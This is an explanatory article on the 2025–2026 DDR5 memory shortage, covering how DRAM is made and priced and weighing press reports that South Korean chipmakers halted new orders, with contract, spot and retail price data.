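# The DDR5 memory shortage of August 2026 and the halt in new orders at South Korean memory makers

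## How memory chips are made, sold and priced

DDR5 is the current standard for the working memory of personal computers and servers. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply. From the second half of 2025, demand from data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) exceeded what these companies could produce, and prices rose steeply. In August 2026 the technology site TechSpot reported that supplies of DDR5 chips had run so low that some South Korean manufacturers had stopped taking new orders until later in the month. It also reported rising prices for enterprise SSDs, the solid-state drives that data centres use. How a halt in orders affects a buyer depends on how that buyer gets its memory. Many buyers never deal with a manufacturer, and those that do can pay quite different prices for the same chip.

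### DRAM, NAND flash and their products

Dynamic random access memory (DRAM) holds the data a processor is working on. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer must keep refreshing it, and the contents vanish when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so it is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs). Enterprise SSDs add stronger error correction, protection against sudden power loss and controllers that can handle continuous heavy use, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share offering.

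Factories make both kinds of memory on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many identical chips. They test the chips, cut them apart and discard the faulty ones. The industry measures capacity in wafers per month, but customers pay for bits, and the number of good bits on a wafer varies widely. In late 2025, only 50–70% of the chips Samsung made on its newest DRAM process worked, against a usual 80%, according to Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD*.

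DRAM and NAND flash need different equipment, so a manufacturer has to replace machines to convert a line and cannot shift output from one product to the other in the middle of a shortage. Lockwood, who writes about storage systems, cites the difference in equipment to dispute the common claim that flash is scarce because manufacturers switched to HBM, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use. The two businesses do compete for floor space, however. Computer Weekly described Samsung and SK hynix taking out flash lines to install DRAM lines.

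A DDR5 chip normally reaches a computer on a module, a small circuit board that carries several chips. Manufacturers state chip capacity in gigabits (Gb) and module capacity in gigabytes (GB). Eight gigabits make a gigabyte, so a 16 Gb chip holds 2 GB, and a 16 GB PC module carries eight such chips. Servers use registered modules, or RDIMMs, which have an extra chip, the register, that relays address and command signals between the processor's memory controller and the DRAM chips. SK hynix sells PC modules of up to 32 GB and server modules of up to 256 GB. Both kinds of module use much the same DDR5 chips, so PC makers and data centres often compete for the same output.

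High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers. The manufacturer makes microscopic holes through the silicon, stacks eight or twelve chips and links them with vertical electrodes. USC's *DRAM Deficit* (2026), a university magazine article, explains that the stack sits on a silicon base right beside the AI processor, while ordinary DRAM chips sit apart on a circuit board. HBM and DDR5 come from the same production lines, as Computer Weekly says. It also treats their circuits as the same, but the holes have to be part of the chip's design, so a finished DDR5 chip can't be turned into HBM. Manufacturers therefore have to choose between the two at the wafer stage. HBM takes more wafer area per gigabyte than DDR5. SK hynix cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that HBM sold for more than five times as much per gigabyte as traditional DRAM in 2025.

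An AI server needs all of these products. HBM supplies data to the AI processors, RDIMMs provide memory for the ordinary processors that coordinate the work, and enterprise SSDs store the data.

### The makers

Worldwide DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce is a Taiwanese firm that tracks memory prices. Samsung had 37.8% of the revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, together took about two thirds, so a stoppage at either would matter well beyond South Korea.

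Most of the rest belongs to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese manufacturer that has grown quickly. The table gives revenue shares from another research firm. The 2025 and second-quarter figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and the latest figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

| Maker | Country | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
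|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| SK hynix | South Korea | 33% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | United States | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | China | 5% | 10% | 9% |

Three Taiwanese firms, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, are much smaller. Nanya's third-quarter revenue of $4.18 billion was about 2% of the market. All three use older processes, and rising prices for DDR4 and the even older DDR3 have lifted their sales, because the three large makers are moving to newer technology and no longer fully meet demand for these chips, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

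Revenue shares only roughly show how much memory each company supplies. A company that sells a lot of HBM earns more per bit, and shares can shift when prices change even if output does not. In the third quarter of 2026, bits shipped grew about 4%, while revenue reached nearly five times its level of a year earlier, 凤凰网 reported, citing Counterpoint's figures.

### From factory to user

The largest buyers deal directly with the manufacturer. At SK hynix, the two biggest customers brought in 14.8% and 12.4% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and sales subsidiaries in the United States accounted for 64.7%. The company sorts its customers into strategic accounts for global equipment makers, core accounts for other leading ones, and local accounts for smaller manufacturers and distributors. Local accounts must pay in cash and can seldom get credit beyond the value of their collateral. These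 credit terms give an idea of how differently the company treats a cloud provider and a small assembler, though they don't directly show who gets chips in a shortage.

Distributors buy from several manufacturers, hold stock and sell it to firms too small or too scattered for manufacturers to supply directly. SK hynix reports that its sales subsidiaries have greatly reduced their reliance on distributors. Module makers such as Transcend, Innodisk and Apacer buy chips and assemble them into modules or drives for PC builders, industrial customers and shops. The shop price of a memory kit therefore includes several companies' margins, and the retailer may have bought its stock weeks or months earlier.

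During a shortage, buyers try to deal directly with memory makers. In late 2025 the PC manufacturer Acer reportedly sent a delegation to buy from Samsung's factories instead of its usual wholesalers, according to Computer Weekly. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would leave the consumer business it ran under the Crucial brand in order to serve larger customers (Fleischer, 2026, *How AI Broke the Memory Market*).

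### Contract prices and spot prices

A contract price is negotiated between a large buyer and a manufacturer. Cloud providers (the companies that run very large data centres), server makers and the big PC and phone brands mostly buy at contract prices. These buyers have traditionally had less security than the word "contract" implies. SK hynix usually agrees quantities and prices with its key customers at the time of purchase, based on market conditions, and those customers can cut, delay or cancel their orders. A buyer and a manufacturer may deal with each other for years, with each price lasting a month or a quarter.

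In the second quarter of 2017, for example, buyers and manufacturers settled most of the quarter's contracts in the second half of April, after the quarter had begun, according to the I-Connect007 trade article *Overall DRAM Market to See Upward Price Trajectory Through 2017*. TrendForce's DRAM analysts expected those contracts to average $27 for a 4 GB module, or about $3.06 for each 4 Gb chip on it. The spot price of such a chip was then $3.32.

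By September 2025, when cloud providers were buying heavily, suppliers had begun delaying their quotes, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). By late 2025 manufacturers were setting prices at the end of each month, and Samsung delayed one month's price list by two weeks while it assessed the situation, Computer Weekly reported. These delays are relevant to August 2026 because a manufacturer can stop quoting for new business for some weeks while its factories run at full output and it continues to supply existing customers.

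The spot price is what a buyer pays for chips or modules for immediate delivery, outside any contract. Distributors, brokers and module makers with surplus stock do much of the selling. Buyers are typically smaller module makers, or manufacturers whose contract supply does not cover an urgent order.

Spot prices can jump even when contract volume barely changes. As a hypothetical example, suppose contract customers buy 95 of every 100 chips and the other five go to the spot market. If output is fixed and contract customers buy two more, a rise of about 2% in contract volume cuts spot supply by 40%, from five chips to three. Buyers who need chips that week will outbid each other for what is left, and anyone holding stock has a reason to wait for a better offer.

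Something similar happened in November 2025. Spot sellers were releasing very limited quantities and few deals went through, yet TrendForce recorded a 7.1% rise in the price of a mainstream DDR4 chip in one week, from $11.07 to $11.86. Loose chips even cost more per gigabit than finished modules of the same capacity, which would be hard to sustain in a busy market. Prices from so few trades reflect how badly the last buyers needed chips, so they are a poor guide to what most of the world's memory cost that week.

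Spot and contract prices influence each other. In early March 2026, spot prices were higher than contract prices and buyers were waiting for the next quarter's negotiations, according to TrendForce (2026). Later that month, flat contract prices kept spot prices from rising much further, according to TrendForce's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). By May, buyers with urgent orders were again raising their bids for DDR5, according to Electronics Media's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update*.

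Spot and contract prices can also move in opposite directions. In July 2019, Japan's controls on exports of three chipmaking materials raised spot prices when traders held little stock. Contract prices fell by more than 10% in the same month, according to I-Connect007's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways*. A jump in spot prices alone is therefore weak evidence of a general shortage.

### Allocation and long-term agreements

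When orders exceed output, manufacturers ration chips, which the industry calls allocation. They divide capacity among products and markets as well as customers, so a PC maker can lose supply because a manufacturer is using more of its wafers for server memory. SK hynix acknowledged in its July 2026 prospectus that demand had exceeded its supply in recent quarters.

A buyer's priority depends partly on what it will pay. Late in 2025, cloud providers were paying more to secure supply, and other buyers had to follow to keep their allocation, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Rationing also distorts orders. SK hynix warns investors that customers who fear a shortage may order ahead, which would push orders above real demand.

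Buyers can avoid this queue through long-term agreements, which commit maker and buyer to volumes for more than a year. In May 2026 all three large manufacturers were discussing multi-year contracts, and SK hynix was considering structures different from its usual ones, according to The Korea Times (2026). Micron presented its version, called Strategic Customer Agreements, with its results for the fiscal third quarter of 2026. The terms can be hard on buyers. Khein-Seng Pua, who heads the flash-storage company Phison, said manufacturers were demanding three years' payment in advance (quoted in Lockwood).

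By the fourth quarter of 2026, price ceilings in such agreements covered nearly half of the volume that buyers procured, according to TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq. In its *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, the research firm TechInsights expects the agreements to make large buyers less dependent on the spot market and perhaps to dampen price swings. Buyers without an agreement may well see the opposite effect, because committed volumes leave less supply for them. The agreements also do not limit demand. North American cloud providers ordered additional RDIMMs after signing theirs, and TrendForce gives these extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

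### Why new factories take years

Manufacturers used to increase output largely by moving to finer processes, which fit more bits on each wafer. Micron told analysts in 2026 that these moves had become slower or brought smaller gains, that HBM was using more wafers, and that adding wafer capacity now required building factories on new sites. A new process can also reduce output at first, because fewer of the early chips work.

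New memory factories take years to build. SK hynix began building its first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2025 and expects to open the first cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines, in the first quarter of 2027. It then has to install and adjust the equipment, and in busy periods some machines arrive more than a year after they are ordered. At Cheongju, where it extended an existing site, SK hynix opened a cleanroom in October 2025, started its first wafers the following quarter and planned to increase production gradually. That plant mainly makes HBM and other high-performance DRAM, so PC buyers will see little of its output directly. 凤凰网 reported that Counterpoint expects the industry's main new factories to start production only in 2028.

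Such delays also make manufacturers wary, because a factory they order in a boom may open in a slump. SK hynix names this as a cause of past gluts.

### From the glut of 2023 to the shortage

Demand for memory was strong in 2021 and the first half of 2022 but then weakened, and prices began to fall in the third quarter of 2022. By the first quarter of 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, and SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won that year. Stocks returned to normal in 2024, but manufacturers had declined to build new factories after the glut, as Lockwood notes, and they gave much of their limited cleanroom space to HBM. There was still little sign of a general shortage, and TrendForce forecast that contract prices of conventional DRAM would fall by 8–13% in the first quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive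 DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board*. Spot prices began to rise sharply in May 2025, and by September purchases by cloud providers were tightening contract supply as well. The price of a 32 GB DDR5 module rose from $149 at the end of September to $239 in November, when TrendForce (2025) expected contract prices to rise by 45–50% over the quarter. It forecast a further rise of 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026.

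## The press reports that orders had stopped

TechSpot reported in November 2025 that South Korean manufacturers had stopped taking new DDR5 orders. The article's latest contract prices are for the third quarter of 2025, and it refers to 2026 as the year ahead, so the date of August 2026 is almost certainly a mistake. No separate TechSpot report of a halt in August 2026 is known. In the same weeks of autumn 2025, several publications reported that Samsung had suspended contract prices for DDR5, and TechSpot was probably describing the same event.

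### What TechSpot reported

TechSpot wrote that DDR5 chips had run so low that some South Korean manufacturers had "halted new orders until later this month". It did not name the manufacturers or say where the information came from. The article also reported price rises of 15–35% for enterprise SSDs and 40–50% for RDIMMs, but it did not report a halt in SSD orders.

TechSpot probably published its article a few days after 4 November 2025, so "later this month" meant the middle or end of November. The article gave $33 as the day's highest price for a 16 Gb DDR5 chip, up from $20 a little over a week earlier. The highest price on 4 November was $24, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM 'Panic Buying'... Samsung Also Postpones Price Negotiations*. By 8 January 2026, Ngo had cited TechSpot's comparison of memory prices with gold in *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold*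 (2026). The article's number, 110173, also fits a date before 9 August 2026, when TechSpot published *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026) as number 113406.

TechSpot did not make clear whether the "manufacturers" were chip makers or module makers. Elsewhere, the article uses the word for both, including the module makers Corsair, Crucial and Adata. Module makers had reason to turn orders away, because some of them "can't buy even if they have the money", according to The FPS Review's *DRAM Prices Skyrocket to a Record 171% YoY Level as Shortages Continue*. PC Gamer repeated a claim that Adata, Crucial, Corsair and G.Skill were all declining new orders, but none of those four brands is South Korean.

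### The probable source

TechSpot's account closely resembles a report in the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese business newspaper. TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge by 171.8%* summarises that report and gives the same yearly rise in contract prices and the same comparison with gold as TechSpot. According to TweakTown's summary, Korean memory manufacturers were not even giving quotes and were "completely out of stock" of DDR5. TechSpot's sentence about halted orders may well be a less precise version of that claim.

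If so, the manufacturers were probably chip makers, because TweakTown describes Corsair as a customer competing with AI companies for chip makers' capacity. However, the link to the Commercial Times is an inference from the matching details. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices skyrocket 171% year-over-year, outpacing the rate of gold price increases* drew on the same newspaper report but did not mention halted orders or missing quotes.

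Three other figures in TechSpot's article also appear in a separate Tom's Hardware story based on reporting by DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper. Tom's Hardware wrote that Samsung had raised server SSD prices by up to 35% and RDIMM contract prices by as much as 50%, and that large cloud providers were receiving only 70% of the server DRAM they ordered. TechSpot seems to have combined several reports, and its claim that orders had halted is the hardest to trace.

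### Samsung's suspension of contract prices

TrendForce's *DRAM Quotes Reportedly Shift to Monthly as Samsung Largely Halts Contracts* (3 November 2025) gives the best account of what had stopped. It cites an earlier Commercial Times report that large Korean and US chip makers had paused new quotes to business customers for a week in October. By November, the market rumour was that Samsung had paused DDR5 contract pricing, others might follow, and quotes were unlikely to return before mid-November.

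In addition to the rumour, TrendForce observed that Samsung had "largely halted contract offers" and that other suppliers were waiting to see what happened. It said some suppliers were still quoting, though mostly passively, and had closed very few deals in October.

Two days later, The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that Samsung had moved its DDR5 price negotiations from October to mid-November. SK hynix and Micron had reportedly postponed talks similarly. An unnamed industry insider told the paper that some negotiations had been postponed, but the exact scope was hard to define because each company buys on different terms.

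TrendForce and the Korean paper match TechSpot's account on the country, the product and the expected restart. Computer Weekly's report that Samsung delayed one month's price list by two weeks also fits. The main difference is that TrendForce and the Korean paper describe a pause in pricing, while TechSpot describes a pause in orders.

Spot prices were rising by as much as $1 a day, so a contract price set in early November might look cheap by the end of the month. Overclock3D's *The memory shortage has arrived, and it's going to get worse* gives this as Samsung's reason for waiting to set contract prices. The Asia Business Daily also reported that the delay was meant to secure higher contract prices, and that some analysts thought the three large makers might use it to concentrate on big global customers who could pay them.

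### What a halt could mean for buyers

The mildest kind of halt is a pause in quotes, which leaves agreed deliveries untouched. A manufacturer might instead turn away new customers while still serving existing ones. *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* (Wang, 2026) reports that the distributor did this in autumn 2026. A stricter policy would refuse any volume beyond existing contracts, even to established customers. The most severe halt would stop all shipments.

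TechSpot's phrase "new orders", read literally, best fits a refusal to sell extra volume, because it does not distinguish between old and new customers and does not cover deliveries on earlier orders. But the expected restart better fits a pause in price quotes. Chips take months to make, so a manufacturer that had run out could hardly expect to rebuild its stock within weeks, though it could set a new price in that time.

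A pause in quotes can also stop orders. SK hynix usually settles prices only at the time of purchase, so a customer without a quote may be unable to place an order. TechSpot's wording could therefore fairly describe what buyers experienced, even if the manufacturers had only suspended their quotes.

Extra volume was also scarce. TechSpot reported that SK hynix had sold all its DRAM, NAND flash and HBM into the following year. A representative of the materials and equipment industry told The Asia Business Daily that memory companies were cutting the stock they sold on demand and encouraging customers to sign contracts of several months. Customers who needed chips at once then had to pay more for them. A buyer that waited until mid-November for a quote could still have failed to get the quantity it wanted.

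The evidence for a ban on new customers is much weaker. PC Gamer reported that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were not accepting customers until the end of the year, but it attributed this to an analyst known only as nvda-fy2026q1. TrendForce observed that some suppliers were still quoting prices, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban across the industry.

Shipments continued, but they appear to have been rationed. Cloud providers were receiving about 70% of what they ordered, and TechSpot put the figure for equipment manufacturers at 30–40%. A buyer who received only a third of an order was in serious trouble. On 12 November 2025, TrendForce reported that critically low inventories were slowing shipments and leaving demand unmet.

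### How reliable the reports are

Small changes in wording made the pause sound more drastic. Wccftech cited DigiTimes in reporting that Samsung had halted DDR5 contract pricing, but also wrote that companies had "stopped taking more DDR orders". Five accounts of the same few weeks differ on who stopped, what they stopped and for how long.

| Publication | Who had stopped | What had stopped | Expected restart |
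|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Samsung | Most contract offers | Rumoured to be mid-November at the earliest |
| The Asia Business Daily | Samsung; reportedly also SK hynix and Micron | Contract price negotiations | Mid-November, with doubts |
| TweakTown | Korean memory manufacturers | Price quotes | Not given |
| TechSpot | Some South Korean manufacturers | New DDR5 orders | Later in the month |
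| PC Gamer | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron | Accepting customers | End of the year |

These five accounts are not all independent of one another, because TweakTown and Tom's Hardware relied on the Commercial Times, and The Asia Business Daily, PC Gamer and Wccftech cited DigiTimes. A summary on Slashdot, *DRAM Costs Surge Past Gold as AI Demand Strains Supply*, gives the same example as Tom's Hardware, a Corsair memory kit that had risen from $91 to $183. The number of websites carrying the story is therefore weak evidence of how many people knew what Samsung had decided.

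Some outlets also introduced errors when they repeated earlier reports. The Asia Business Daily quoted a DigiTimes forecast that the price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip could pass $30. PC Gamer gave what appears to be the same forecast for 16 GB of memory, which is eight times as much. The FPS Review gave $13 as the October price of a 16 GB module, but that was almost certainly the price of a single chip. Outlets that confuse gigabits with gigabytes may also report a suspended quote as a refused order.

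The original reports rely mostly on unnamed sources. In The Asia Business Daily's article, the named sources were Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, who spoke about the supply bottleneck, and Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, who spoke about prices. Ahn thought buyers might refuse to pay $23–30 a chip and attributed deals near $30 to urgent need or panic. Only unnamed insiders described the postponed talks and the shrinking spot supply.

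Many companies in the supply chain also gain when buyers expect a shortage. Chip makers can ask for higher contract prices, and distributors and module makers can sell their existing stock for more. Several of these articles included a forecast of severe shortages from Chen Libai, the chairman of Adata, which sells memory. The Asia Business Daily described small companies rushing to buy because they felt it was "buy now or never", and reports of halted orders could easily add to that rush.

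The reports may still be true despite the manufacturers' interest in higher prices, which would partly explain the pause if they were holding back quotes to get better prices. TrendForce observed that Samsung had largely halted offers, and the Korean insider admitted that some talks had slipped, so a pause in pricing is quite likely. The evidence that manufacturers refused all new orders is weaker.

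Neither Samsung nor SK hynix appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the halt. Samsung would not comment on its pricing or customers when Reuters asked, and SK hynix said it was adding capacity, according to a Reuters article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). SK hynix later admitted that it could not meet demand, which confirms the shortage but does not show whether the company ever stopped taking orders.

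### The return of contract deals

Contract deals resumed before the end of November 2025. On 28 November, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) reported that major suppliers were reaching agreements quickly and raising prices. Suppliers gave priority to server customers, and PC makers received flat or reduced allocations. The Reuters article in The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Samsung had raised server memory prices by up to 60% that month. Neither Korean company announced the date when orders reopened, but the pause ended in higher prices, as The Asia Business Daily's sources had suggested it would.

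Manufacturers continued to use delay as a bargaining tool. At the end of January 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jan. 2026* (2026) described major suppliers as "strategically delaying pricing". Around the same time, according to TrendForce, both Korean makers were reportedly rejecting two- to three-year agreements and selling by the quarter because they expected prices to keep rising through 2027. Buyers could still get a contract if they were willing to renegotiate every three months.

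### What DigiTimes reported in summer 2026

On 17 July 2026 Han reported in DigiTimes that tight supply was pushing manufacturers to lock in long-term contracts (*Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts*). On 31 July Han wrote that suppliers were holding firm and that DRAM lead times, the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods, were getting longer (*Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026*). Longer lead times imply that suppliers were still accepting orders.

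Four days later, Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026) cited industry sources who said manufacturers had completed much of their negotiations over the next year's capacity. A buyer left out of those talks might well have struggled to place a new order in August, and that problem would have lasted longer than a halt due to end within the month. TechSpot's own article of 9 August covered the long-term history of memory prices and did not mention a halt.

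Sales figures are also evidence against a general stoppage that summer. The industry's bit shipments still grew in the third quarter of 2026, and cloud providers were able to order extra RDIMMs. By late August TrendForce had reported that the value of 20-day exports rose 504.8% to $9.8 billion. Much of that increase came from higher prices, so it is a poor measure of volume, but it shows that large shipments were still leaving factories. A single manufacturer could still have stopped quoting to smaller customers for a week or two without visibly affecting these totals.

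## What contract, spot and retail prices showed

TrendForce found that spot prices rose more slowly in early August 2026 than in July. A sudden halt in new orders that month should have driven spot prices up within days, because buyers who cannot order from a manufacturer have to look for memory elsewhere. DRAM became far more expensive over the year, but contract, spot and retail prices rose at different times and by different amounts. By November, spot prices were falling while contract prices were still rising.

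### Contract prices

TrendForce surveys the market each quarter and publishes a range for the change in contract prices from the previous quarter. Its main figure covers conventional DRAM, meaning everything except HBM. The range averages server, PC and phone memory and combines buyers who negotiate on very different terms. It does not measure how much memory a buyer could get at those prices.

Contract prices rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), slightly more than the 90–95% TrendForce had forecast. TrendForce's announcements of second- and third-quarter revenue did not include a final percentage for contract prices, so the table uses forecasts for the period after March.

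| Quarter of 2026 | Change on the previous quarter | Kind of figure | Price level (Q4 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93–98% | Result | 1.9–2.0 |
| Second | 58–63% | Forecast of 1 June | 3.0–3.2 |
| Third | 13–18% | Forecast of July, repeated in September | 3.4–3.8 |
| Fourth | 10–15% | Forecast of October, repeated in December | 3.8–4.4 |

If the forecasts were right, conventional DRAM cost about three and a half times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025. The second-quarter forecast was probably close. Evertiq reported that DRAM revenue rose 59.5% that quarter while shipments grew only modestly, so higher prices must account for nearly all of the revenue growth.

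DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, also records the monthly average contract price of the 8 Gb DDR4 PC chip. The price rose from $11.50 in January to $24 in July, the highest since the series began in June 2016, according to 李 in *韩国存储又涨价了！传统DRAM、NAND双双创多年新高*. The steepest rise was from $16 in April to $20 in May. Because the series always tracks the same chip, its prices are easy to compare from month to month. But the largest manufacturers are abandoning DDR4, an older generation, so the chip's price is only an indirect guide to DDR5 prices.

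The DDR4 chip's price roughly doubled, a smaller rise than the table shows, mostly because its starting price, from January, already included part of the first quarter's steep rise. TrendForce's forecasts for the second and third quarters alone compound to an increase of 80–90%, much closer to the DDR4 figure.

Contract prices for PC memory set another record in November, their eighth monthly rise in a row, though weak PC demand slowed the increases, according to the South Korean newspaper 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). A day later, the same paper's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), citing Japan's Nikkei, reported a tenth consecutive monthly record and a price more than double that of late 2025. The two reports probably use different price series. TrendForce expects the quarterly increases to shrink through 2027, to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according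 to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

### How much contracts rose in the third quarter

On 3 July, TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported TrendForce's forecast that prices would rise 13–18% in the third quarter. TrendForce described DRAM as extremely scarce, but it expected weaker demand for consumer devices and already high prices to slow the rise. Four days later, Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) cited industry sources in DigiTimes who said suppliers had signalled increases of around 30%. Server RDIMMs and enterprise SSDs were likely to rise by more. A memory order that cost $1 million in the second quarter would cost $130,000–180,000 more on TrendForce's forecast and about $300,000 more on the suppliers' figure.

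Part of the gap arises because DigiTimes's figure reflected what suppliers asked for at the start of negotiations, and TrendForce was estimating the average price that would be settled. DigiTimes's figure also covered memory in general, including flash, while TrendForce's covered only conventional DRAM.

Long-term agreements may also have widened the gap. Some keep prices within an agreed band, and TrendForce expected those bands to make some sellers' server DRAM prices lag the market average in the fourth quarter, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). A supplier could therefore demand 30% more for the extra RDIMMs that North American cloud providers ordered in the third quarter, while the price of the agreed volume rose much less.

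Total DRAM revenue grew 24.5% in the third quarter. A 30% price rise across the whole market would mean shipments fell by about 4%, whereas a rise of 13–18% would mean they grew by 5–10%. If Counterpoint's 4% rise in shipments is quarter-on-quarter, the average price rose by about 20%. However, TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives the 4% beside a yearly change in revenue, so it may also be year-on-year. All these estimates are rough because revenue includes HBM.

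SK hynix's revenue rose 43.4% and Micron's only 10.4%, and TrendForce attributed SK hynix's lead in average selling prices to sharp increases for cloud customers, as Evertiq reported. Some cloud providers may well have paid the 30% that DigiTimes's sources described. For PC makers, the contract price of the DDR4 chip rose 14.3% in July alone, already within TrendForce's range for the quarter.

An average near the top of TrendForce's range, or a little above it, seems more likely than 30%. TrendForce was still using 13–18% in September. On 1 December it expected the fourth-quarter increase to be smaller than the third quarter's, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). This is consistent with that estimate but doesn't establish the exact number.

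### Spot prices

DRAMeXchange publishes daily average spot prices for precisely defined types of chip. The relevant one here appears as "DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600" in 东方财富网's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日持平* (2026). This chip stores 16 gigabits, arranged as about two billion addresses of eight bits each, and runs at 4,800 or 5,600 million transfers a second. News outlets quote the daily averages without the quantity traded.

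Spot prices for finished DDR5 modules had reached record highs by 21 July, as AI and other server uses absorbed the available supply, according to *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (Han, 2026). Han's sources also said that contract prices had begun to rise more slowly.

On 5 August TrendForce reported that DRAM spot price gains had weakened since late July, according to 证券时报's *机构：DRAM现货价格上涨势头自7月下旬以来有所减弱*. Some small DDR4 and DDR3 chips rose slightly in price, but few were sold. Spot prices were still rising overall, and DDR5 remained very expensive. But if Korean manufacturers had just stopped taking orders, traders with DDR5 in stock could have expected buyers to bid more for it, and prices should have risen faster.

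By November prices were falling outright. 이 (2026) reported in *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* that the DDR5 chip lost about 1% at the start of the month, after the US midterm elections raised fears of lower spending on AI data centres. 서 (2026) reported in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* that two weeks later sellers were cutting prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further falls. DDR4 was the weakest part of the market.

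On 27 November the 16 Gb DDR5 chip averaged $60.33, down 0.71% from the previous trading day, and the 8 Gb DDR4 chip was $42.71, according to 권 (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. The DDR4 chip was about 40% more expensive per gigabit, at $5.34 against $3.77. The DDR5 chip still cost roughly twice as much as in early November 2025.

Contract prices rose during the same weeks. An analyst quoted in 이데일리's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) argued that investors were worrying too much about the spot market. The argument is reasonable, since most memory is sold outside that market. But some sellers were cutting prices to clear stock, so by November a buyer willing to pay $60 could probably find chips.

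### Retail prices

The German hardware site 3DCenter tracks the prices of DDR5 kits in German shops as an index, with July 2025 set at 100. The index stood at 419 in June 2026, 445 in July and 486 in August, according to *DDR5 RAM Prices Hit New Record In August 2026* (Max, 2026). Shop prices thus rose 6% in July and 9% in August. The August figure means prices were nearly five times their July 2025 level, an increase of 386%, not the 486% given in Max's headline.

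A shop index tracks retailers' asking prices but not how many kits they sell. The prices of individual kits can also differ widely from the index. One 64 GB kit in the German survey rose from €181 to €1,093, about six times its old price.

The choice between the lowest price and the average matters even more. On 17 August the lowest US price for a 32 GB DDR5-6000 kit was $392, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*. The average for kits of the same size and speed on PCPartPicker, a price comparison site, was $572, up from $108 a year earlier. The lowest price is closer to what a careful buyer pays, but a discount at one shop can change it.

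The lowest price for 32GB of DDR5-6000 memory passed $400 a week later, when a Corsair kit cost $401; a slower Corsair kit cost $359 (Tom's Hardware, *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $400*). By 14 October, about seven weeks later, the lowest price had risen 12% to $449.97 (Warwick, 2026, *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450*).

Large kits cost much more per gigabyte than small ones. At the US prices of 17 August, a 128 GB kit cost $3,399, or almost $27 per gigabyte, compared with about $12 per gigabyte for the 32 GB kit. A survey of shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, found a similar gap in early November. A kit of two 64 GB modules had risen to ¥550,000, while one kit of two 16 GB modules still sold for less than ¥60,000, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少 [11月前半のメモリ価格]*. Modules of 64 GB normally need denser chips than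 16 GB modules, so a price index for small kits would be a poor guide to what buyers of large kits paid.

### What the chips in a 32 GB kit would cost

A 32 GB kit normally consists of two 16 GB modules, each with eight 16 Gb chips. At the spot price of 27 November, those sixteen chips would cost 16 × $60.33, or $965, excluding circuit boards, assembly, shipping and the retailer's margin.

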